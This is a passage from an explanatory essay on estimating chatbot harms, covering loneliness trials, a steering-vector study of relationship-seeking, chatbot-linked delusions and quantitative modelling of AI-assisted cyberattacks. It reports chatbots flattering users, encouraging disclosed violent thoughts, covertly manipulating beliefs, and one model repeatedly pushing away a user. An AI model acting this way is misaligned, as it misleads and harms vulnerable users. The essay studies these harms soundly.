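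The remaining result therefore concerns duration of use, which the trial did not randomise. MIT Media Lab, where most of the researchers worked, acknowledges in its summary that the study cannot establish the causal effect of duration.

### Why heavy users might be lonelier

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more (reverse causation). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this does not account for people who became lonely during the month.

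Suppose that 5% of participants went through a breakup or a similar setback during the trial, which raised their loneliness by half a point and their chatbot use by 4.5 minutes a day. If the standard deviation of daily use is 3 minutes, these setbacks would create a link of about 0.036 points of loneliness per standard deviation of use. That is as large as the link in the table, even though the chatbot in this example has no effect on anyone.

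Comparing the assigned modes is a weak test of whether more minutes of use cause more loneliness. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. If minutes caused loneliness at the rate in the table, the extra 1.8 minutes should have made the engaging-voice group about 0.02 points lonelier. That group was, if anything, slightly less lonely. But the trial was too small to detect a difference that small, and a friendly voice might reduce loneliness in ways unrelated to time.

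The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, possibly because of the chatbot, the season or the holidays. The least active participant still averaged a minute a day, so the curve has no measured value at zero dose. To estimate the harm of 5 minutes a day compared with none, an analyst would have to extend the curve beyond the data.

Following people for longer helps show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but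 chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. The direction therefore seems to depend partly on the questionnaire. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. That mechanism is plausible, but a setback that makes someone withdraw from friends could produce the same pattern.

### Trials with a comparison group

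Trials avoid reverse causation by assigning some people to use a chatbot and others not to use one. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, reports the trial that comes closest to randomising the amount of use. In early 2026, half of its 12,365 French adults were assigned to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The assigned conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the people assigned to talk to AI also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they rated the conversations as pleasant.

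This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation with minutes, but it gives only one step on a dose-response curve. The comparison group also kept its usual AI use, so its dose was not zero. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists the number of days on which people talked to AI about personal matters as an outcome, which makes a rough slope possible:

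effect per day of use = effect of assignment on loneliness / effect of assignment on days of use

Suppose that telling participants to discuss their personal lives with an AI every day raised loneliness by 0.09 standard deviations and added 18 days of personal conversations. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.005 standard deviations per added day. This calculation assumes that every day has the same effect and that the instruction affected loneliness only through the conversations. Both assumptions are doubtful. Being told to discuss their personal lives every day might make people brood whether or not they use AI. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they reported their own loneliness.

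A comparison activity helps separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily reflection. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student or writing a short journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after using the chatbot than after journaling, but that only those who had texted another student were less lonely two weeks later.

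Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared at least 10 minutes a day with a companion chatbot to the same time spent on word games. It found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. With only 183 people, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be large for three weeks. The French researchers planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The smaller trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to appear in the French one, so the two results are compatible.

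### Setting the dose inside the model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the strength of an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour instead of the amount of use. This behaviour includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found a direction in these numbers that separates warm, friendly replies from cold, formal ones. They then added a multiple of it to the activations of the open model Llama-3.1-70B:

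new activations = original activations + *λ* × steering vector

The dose is the multiplier *λ*, which was set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A value of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and negative values make it colder. A preliminary study of 297 people confirmed that the perceived behaviour rose linearly with *λ*, with little loss of coherence. The dose was also hard for users to change. When simulated users asked the model to be friendlier or more like a tool, a strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given only written style instructions.

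As the dose of relationship-seeking rose from a strength of −1.5 to 1.5, the share of sycophantic answers on standard tests also rose, from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking may therefore be effects of flattery and agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered questions again.

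The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month or measured at its end.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
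| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

These averages don't show the shape of the curves. Appeal and attachment were highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1, where people may have found the model's displays of emotion off-putting. A curve that rises and then falls is called non-monotone. Comparing only strengths 0 and 1 could have shown little difference and missed the peak between them.

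Kirk and colleagues fitted these curves with a cubic formula:

outcome = *a* + *bλ* + *cλ*² + *dλ*³

A positive *b* with negative *c* and *d* makes the curve rise around zero and bend down at higher strengths. A cubic has four coefficients, and the trial tested only five strengths, so the data provide little check on the curve's exact shape. Of the strengths tested, 0.5 scored highest, but the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

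A peak in the average may also not describe any individual. Suppose half of users become steadily more attached as strength increases, while the other half lose interest sharply above 0.5. The average would fall at high strengths even though the first half were most attached there. This matters for a risk assessment if the people who keep responding are also the most vulnerable. Other outcomes had different shapes. For example, the belief that AI is actually conscious rose in a straight line with strength.

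### What changed over four weeks

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time and the colder ones more so. People also felt less understood, with ratings falling by 1.7 points a week across all strengths.

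By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect a goodbye more than steadily growing attachment. Multiplying the weekly rise by 52 would give about 100 points in a year, the whole width of the scale.

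They also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two trials. Goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting, so goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

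For each participant, Kirk and colleagues then checked whether liking had fallen while sadness at parting had risen. They called this combination a signal of dependency and found it in 23% of people. To express the effect of relationship-seeking, they used the number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without)

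The result was 23, or about 4.3 extra people in every 100. It was 11 when people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations were compared with people who had neither. These figures are useful for comparing designs, but "harm" is a strong word for the outcome, because the classification depends on whether two trends go up or down, however slightly, and nobody diagnosed these participants with dependence.

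The direct measures of health showed no benefit or harm from relationship-seeking. People felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to the warmer models, but the effect faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had a single session, and the political group was slightly better off, so emotional conversations may fail to help rather than cause harm.

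The null result for emotional health is fairly precise, but as with the loneliness scale, a small shift in the average can add many severe cases. If severe means at least two standard deviations worse than the original average, a harmful shift of 0.05 standard deviations, the largest within the interval, would add about 2,800 cases per million people.

### How relationship-seeking are real models?

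To relate their dose scale to products, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded how relationship-seeking each reply was from 1 to 10. It also graded the steered Llama's replies at each of its five strengths, so the researchers could convert any model's score into an equivalent steering strength. The median model released in 2025 had an equivalent strength of 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.39. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year.

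The researchers stress that 0.28 is closer to the peak at 0.5 than to the other strengths they tested, but it is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0. The conversion also uses single replies, while attachment develops over weeks of conversation. The median gives an obscure model the same weight as ChatGPT, so it does not measure the dose that the average user receives. It is mainly useful for showing that ordinary products could reach the peak. If the curve holds for them, making a model moderately friendlier would increase attachment, while making it much friendlier might reduce it.

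### Could these data give a benchmark dose?

Applying the method roughly to Kirk and colleagues' results shows where it fails. Most attachment measures averaged between 42 and 50 points, so a benchmark response of 5%, the European default, is a change of a little over 2 points. Sadness at parting differed by 6 points between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, whose average strengths were 1.5 apart. If sadness changed linearly with strength, an increase of about 0.6 in strength would produce the benchmark response.

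That increase has no natural starting point. A strength of 0 is Llama's ordinary behaviour, not an absence of friendliness, so it isn't equivalent to a dose of zero micrograms. If the increase were measured from 0, the benchmark dose would be about 0.6, and the median 2025 model would be below it. If it were measured from the coldest model, at −1, the benchmark dose would be about −0.4, and the median model would be far above it.

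Under EPA's approach, there might be no benchmark dose. Analysts who follow it often set the benchmark response at one standard deviation. For sadness at parting, one standard deviation is at least 15 points, because people who chose to say goodbye averaged 66 and the others 36. The 6-point difference between the warm and cold models is far below that threshold.

A benchmark dose is useful as a limit only if higher doses are worse, but here attachment peaks and then falls. A regulator who capped relationship-seeking at 0.5 would allow the setting that produced the most attachment and ban a stronger one that produced less. Banning a range of strengths would make more sense on this curve, but the edges of that range would depend heavily on the cubic formula.

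The outcome is also a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the harm of interest. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate because long studies have linked it to strokes. Nobody has shown that a given rise in sadness at parting leads to a given amount of illness or isolation, and in this trial attachment rose without a measurable change in health. Other surrogates have the same weakness. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), a further analysis of the 981 ChatGPT users, people assigned to personal conversations shifted their stated preference away from humans by 10.3% and towards AI by 11.6%. This could be an early sign of withdrawal from other people, or just familiarity with a new option. Even questionnaires about dependence may be unreliable, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) finds that young adults' own accounts of their dependence do not match some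 measures based on scales and time spent.

These trials were also short, lasting a month or less, whereas toxicologists derive a lifetime reference dose from animal studies that can last most of a rat's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of long-term studies among the main limits of the evidence on AI and mental health. Extending a four-week result to years of use requires assumptions about the mechanism that the trials did not test.

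Finally, some doses of chatbot use may help people. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot, including when they did this daily for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being than students without it. A benchmark dose for harm doesn't account for these benefits. Vitamins pose a similar problem. Too little or too much can cause illness, so nutritionists set a recommended intake as well as an upper limit.

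Estimating a benchmark dose for chatbot use would require a trial that randomly assigns people to different amounts of use, including none, and follows them long enough to count clinical outcomes. Researchers could not ethically ask vulnerable teenagers to spend three hours a day with a companion chatbot. They could instead recruit adults who already use one that much and pay randomly chosen groups to cut down by different amounts. Fréget and colleagues planned to ask participants how much money they would want in return for giving up personal AI use for a week, which would indicate roughly how much such a trial would cost.

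## Estimating risk when the mechanism is unknown

A trial tests particular people using one chatbot for a set length of time. Regulators also need estimates for other people, heavier use and next year's chatbot. To extend the result to these cases, an analyst needs a reason to expect that the exposure will act in the same way. For chemicals, that reason often comes from knowing the mechanism.

### What the mechanism changed for saccharin

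In the 1970s, experiments on rats suggested that saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer. JECFA, an expert committee that advises two United Nations agencies on food additives, halved the acceptable daily intake of saccharin to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight while it waited for more research, including on how the tumours arose.

Very large doses of sodium saccharin make tiny solid particles form in rats' urine. The particles injure the bladder lining, and tumours can arise as the lining repeatedly grows back. This doesn't happen in people because their urine has a different composition. *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* reports that JECFA concluded that the tumours were specific to male rats and that exposure soon after birth was critical. Studies of people had not found an increase in bladder cancer.

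JECFA put the limit back to 5 milligrams per kilogram a day. According to *Safety and efficacy of sodium saccharin when used as a feed flavour*, rats had shown no relevant effects at 500 milligrams per kilogram a day, and JECFA divided this dose by 100. In *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, Marchitti, Boon and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the American Beverage Association, also judge the rat mechanism irrelevant to humans. Their figures imply that a 60-kilogram adult would need about 1,500 packets of sweetener a day to reach 500 milligrams per kilogram.

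Once analysts knew the mechanism, they could tell that the rat result did not carry over to people and that newborns were the most susceptible animals. They also had no reason to extrapolate linearly to ordinary doses, because the injury requires the particles.

EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) turn this kind of reasoning into rules. Assessors use the straight line by default when scientists don't know enough about how a chemical causes cancer, but they can derive a reference dose instead if the evidence supports a nonlinear mechanism. Studies rarely test susceptible people directly, so assessors list the key steps by which the chemical does harm and ask whose genes, illnesses or age make each step more likely. The mechanism also affects how much the length of exposure matters. Years of small doses may do little if the body repairs the damage overnight, but damage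 that it can't repair will accumulate.

### Two mechanisms that fit the same data

Nobody can yet choose between curves in this way for chatbots. Suppose researchers randomly assign 4,000 adults to spend 0, 10, 20 or 30 minutes a day with a companion chatbot for a year, and a regulator wants to know the risk of severe loneliness at three hours a day.

One possible mechanism is replacement. The chatbot takes the place of an evening phone call to a friend, and once the call has gone, extra minutes do little further harm. Another is a feedback loop, in which each conversation leaves the user more withdrawn and makes the next one more harmful. Two formulas could represent the added risk, in percentage points, at *x* minutes a day:

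replacement: 5*x* / (*x* + 40)

feedback: 0.05*x* + 0.0007*x*²

| Minutes a day | Severely lonely in the trial | Replacement curve | Feedback curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 180 | No data | 9.1% | 36.7% |

With 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily move a result by 0.7 percentage points, so the trial cannot distinguish the curves. At three hours, the added risk is 4.1 points on one curve and 31.7 on the other. If 200,000 people use the chatbot that much, the estimate is about 8,000 extra cases on the first curve and about 63,000 on the second.

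Telling the curves apart at these low doses would take well over 10,000 people per group. Testing the mechanism might be quicker. If the harm comes from replacing evening calls, people who had no such calls beforehand should come to little harm, and the researchers could look for that difference among their existing participants.

### Why a result may not hold for the next model

A new version of a chatbot can behave quite differently from the old one. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day. The messages portray a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and progresses from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about the AI. Four trained raters judged when each model first framed the situation in clinical terms.

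| Older model | Day | Newer model | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 |

Each model had only one conversation, so some of the gaps may be due to chance, but all five pairs changed in the same direction. Other behaviour did not improve correspondingly. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem two weeks earlier than GPT-4o but never suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot, which GPT-4o did once.

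Some findings carry over from one model to another. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), conversations with GPT-4o, some of them secretly manipulative, shifted people's beliefs by an average of 15.7 points. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants found an average shift of 15.8. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that several newer models fail in a similar mix of ways, but its test covered only single exchanges, so it could not detect problems that develop over weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists changes of model version among the threats to a trial's validity. Without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to predict which findings will still hold after a model update.

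It is also difficult to isolate one version's effect using hospital records. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of their 28 Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery. This could be because GPT-4o was unusually harmful, but also because more people were using chatbots and more clinicians were asking about them. The notes name ChatGPT for only 15 of the 28 patients.

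### Tangled cases and unlisted failures

Separating the causes of a single case is just as hard. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion. She had a mild fever and a racing heart, believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting she had supernatural powers. An infection, lack of sleep, the chatbot and an emerging psychotic illness could each have contributed, and the insomnia might have helped cause the psychosis, been a symptom of it or resulted from late-night chatting. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors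 and not the primary cause.

Occasionally the type of disease can be evidence of its cause. EPA's guidelines give the example of vinyl chloride, which doctors linked to a very rare liver cancer in workers who had inhaled it. Delusions about AI are weaker evidence of chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients who had built AI into their delusions without any documented chatbot use, the same number as those whose psychosis a chatbot had reportedly worsened.

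A mechanism also helps assessors decide what to test for. If they assume flattery is the whole problem, they will miss other failures. On 28 of the 30 days in Sterna and colleagues' script, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to stop talking to it, beginning when his experiences were still mild. The model would score very well on a test for flattery, although this rejection might leave a lonely person worse off.

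An estimate that adds up the risks of listed failures implicitly assigns zero risk to any unlisted failure. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) built their list of behaviours partly by reading the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

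### The mechanism proposed for chatbot-related delusions

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional mechanism for these delusions. It begins with ordinary use, such as help with work. The user comes to trust the chatbot and turns to personal or philosophical subjects, and loneliness or stress makes long sessions more likely. Then the user confides an unusual idea. A friend might raise doubts, but the chatbot tends to agree and may invent facts that support the idea. As the user becomes more convinced, the chatbot agrees more, and lost sleep and isolation strengthen this loop.

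If this is right, assessors would know what to measure in a new model and which users to worry about most. The evidence is much better for some links than for others.

The first link is between vulnerability and heavy use. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed young American adults. Among AI users whose questionnaire scores suggested an elevated risk of psychosis, 22% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of other users. A single survey cannot show whether the elevated risk or the heavy use came first, and *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* warns that heavy use may be an early sign of illness rather than its cause.

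Researchers have stronger evidence for the chatbots' side of the loop. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues, in a study published in *Science*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot messages they studied, but they had no comparison group of users who stayed well.

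Experiments have also tested whether such replies make people surer of false beliefs. For *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, and a chatbot showed them another sequence. Someone who guesses "goes up by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 may take this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot picked the example to fit the guess.

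Only 5.9% of people using the ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic. Flattery may matter less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% of people using a version told to praise them found the rule. But with about 100 people per group, that difference from the ordinary chatbot could be chance. The experiment took about five minutes and concerned a belief that nobody cared about, so it was very different from a delusion.

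There is less evidence for the whole loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected, and reports that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. But with some 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, and all the users had been chosen because they had delusions. The simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) show that even a perfectly logical user could spiral into delusion. Vulnerability may therefore not be necessary, but a simulation cannot show how often this happens to real people.

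The evidence for the final link, from the loop to illness, consists of case reports, hospital notes and personal accounts such as those from the Human Line Project. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented users. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) conclude in *Characterizing the spiral* that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion.

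### What smoking research achieved without a mechanism

Epidemiologists can establish that something is harmful without knowing the mechanism. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely to be smokers than other patients were, and they later followed tens of thousands of British doctors. By the mid-1960s the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was overwhelming, but biologists took another three decades to trace how a chemical in smoke damages a particular gene in lung cells.

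In 1965 Hill set out nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. He did not treat them as a checklist to score. Applied to chatbot use and psychosocial harm, they give a mixed picture:

1. Strength: Smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. In the trial of 981 ChatGPT users, the heavier users were only slightly lonelier than the rest.
2. Consistency: The French trial found that daily personal conversations with AI increased loneliness. A much smaller trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games found no significant effect.
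3. Specificity: Loneliness and delusions have many other causes. This counts for little, since smoking also causes many diseases and most of those have other causes.
4. Temporality: In trials the exposure clearly comes first. Among the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, although 17 were having their first psychotic episode, so the order is often unclear.
5. Gradient: Heavier users were lonelier, but they chose how much to use the chatbot. When researchers set the strength of relationship-seeking themselves, attachment peaked and then fell. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate AI use might be beneficial and extreme use harmful.
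6. Plausibility: The experiments on agreement and false confidence make harm plausible, but what seems plausible depends on what scientists already believe.
7. Coherence: If chatbots caused many psychoses, new cases should have risen as chatbots spread. The Vanderbilt and Danish studies can't test this because they counted only cases in which the notes mentioned AI.
8. Experiment: The French trial provides this for loneliness. For delusions, the nearest thing is a case reported by Pierre and colleagues, in which a woman relapsed after returning to her chatbot, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotic drugs.
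9. Analogy: *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests folie à deux, in which one person's delusion spreads to another, as the closest match. Augustin and colleagues accept this only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on.

There is a reasonable case, based mainly on one large trial, that daily personal conversations with AI can increase loneliness. The case that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker.

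The risk from smoking was also easier to estimate than the risk from chatbots, because people could count their cigarettes and the product changed slowly. When manufacturers introduced "light" cigarettes, machines measured less tar in them, but smokers inhaled more deeply to compensate, and the expected fall in lung cancer risk did not occur. Chatbots change far more often, and users adapt to them as well.

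### Defaults, uncertainty factors and probability bounds

The simplest substitute for a mechanism is a default, an assumption that stands until someone has better evidence. EPA's straight line is cautious when toxicologists extend it downwards from high doses, because many alternatives predict less risk at low doses. It may not be cautious when analysts extend it upwards from light chatbot use. In the invented loneliness trial, a straight line through the 30-minute result predicts an added risk of about 13 points at three hours, less than half of what the feedback curve predicts. A more cautious default would treat each new model as no safer than the worst comparable one until researchers have tested it.

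Uncertainty factors add a safety margin instead. The 100 in JECFA's calculation is conventionally a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans. Suppose a month-long trial finds no harm from 30 minutes a day with a chatbot. An analyst might divide the 30 minutes by 3 because some users are more vulnerable than the participants, by 3 again because years of use may do more harm than a month, and by 3 again because the model has changed. The limit would then be about one minute a day, or about two seconds if each factor were 10.

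Toxicologists can check their factors against decades of data on many chemicals. No such record exists for chatbots, so any factor would be close to a guess. Dividing the dose also assumes that less is safer, which was not true of relationship-seeking.

Probability bounds avoid choosing a single value. The analyst works out the lowest and highest risks compatible with the evidence. Under the mechanism proposed by Olisaeloka and colleagues, the people in most danger are both vulnerable and heavy users. If an analyst knows only the share *a* who are vulnerable and the share *b* who are heavy users, the share who are both must lie within these limits:

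max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share who are both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

Among the AI users in Buck and Maheux's survey, 28.5% had an elevated risk score and 13.4% used chatbots several times a day. From those figures alone, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 13.4%, and assuming independence gives an estimate of 3.8%. Because the same respondents answered both questions, the overlap could be measured directly, and it was 6.3%. Assuming independence would have missed about two fifths of the users with both characteristics, the group of most concern.

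Analysts can draw similar bounds around a whole dose-response curve. In the loneliness example, the added risk at three hours would run from 4 to 32 points if the truth lies between the two mechanisms considered. This range may be too wide to settle a decision, but it shows which measurement would narrow it most.

### Repeating key studies for each model generation

The most direct way to check whether a result still holds is to repeat the study on the new model. A year-long trial is too slow, but a simulated script like Sterna and colleagues' needs no participants, and developers could run it hundreds of times before each release. Short experiments on people are also cheap, and Batista and Griffiths paid each participant $1.10, or about $600 in all.

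Researchers could then save long trials for models whose quick-test results differ sharply from their predecessors'. They should also run long trials on some of the other models, to check that the quick tests track long-term harm. If long-term harm rose and fell with a quick test's results over several generations of models, that would also be evidence about the mechanism.

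## Modelling misuse as a sequence of events

Serious attacks are too rare and too well hidden for analysts to fit a dose-response curve. Analysts therefore divide an attack into smaller events whose probabilities they can estimate, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents.

One of the most detailed versions of this for AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

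1. Choose the attack scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as test scores, from which to infer the other numbers.
5. Estimate uplift, the increase over baseline in what attackers can do and in the resulting risk.
6. Combine everything by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs to get a distribution of results.

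### Scenarios and their parts

A scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity, actors range from hobbyists to the best units of leading states, and targets range from small firms to power grids. Standard lists of all three give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour attacks that have been common. They also look for scenarios in which AI might give attackers a skill they lack, multiply the number of attempts or make something new possible.

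The risk in each scenario is a product of four factors:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $13.5 million |

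The damage more than triples even though no factor rises by more than half. An evaluator who tested only whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would find that the likelihood rises by half, but would miss the increases in the other factors.

The probability of success is usually the hardest factor to estimate, so Murray and colleagues split it further. Suppose the attack has four stages and AI helps only with the first.

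| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the victim's network | 20% | 30% |
| Stay unnoticed | 50% | 50% |
| Reach something valuable | 40% | 40% |
| Obtain payment | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 2% | 3% |

Each percentage is a conditional probability, the chance of completing a stage for an attacker who has completed the stages before it:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

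The 50% for staying unnoticed therefore applies to attackers who have already got in, who are probably more skilled than average.

An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If the attacker can try two independent methods, with success rates of 20% and 10%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is at most 20%. Murray and colleagues use separate rules for the two cases.

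Splitting an attack into more stages makes each one easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But a list of specific routes into a network will leave some out, while an expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get in can draw on everything they know about such break-ins. Experts may also picture a different attack at each stage, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a stage directly, and include only stages whose failure would end the attack.

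### Estimating the baseline

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues use historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and then ask a specialist to review each scenario. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

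The data are poor even for ordinary cybercrime. The companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), points out that attackers publish little and mostly mention their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

### Inferring uplift from test scores

Nobody has measured how often real criminals succeed with each new AI model. The most direct substitute is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. But these studies are expensive, and their results apply to models that are soon out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use AI benchmarks as their key risk indicators. They look for respected benchmarks that are relevant to a stage of the attack and that the best models cannot yet complete. For cyberattacks, they chose Cybench,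 a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, built on 40 real software vulnerabilities.

Experts have to estimate how the four factors change with these scores. Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts what a given factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve that task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. In the invented example, the experts might put the chance of getting in at 22% if the AI can solve only an easy task and 30% if it can solve a hard one. Analysts can then interpolate between these estimates and work out a new model's risk from its score, without asking the experts again.

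This assumes that models solve tasks in order of difficulty. In practice a model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one, and the analyst then has to decide which level it has reached.

A Bayesian network connects the test score to the four factors. In this diagram, each node is an uncertain quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. The score has an arrow to each factor because a more capable AI may affect all four.

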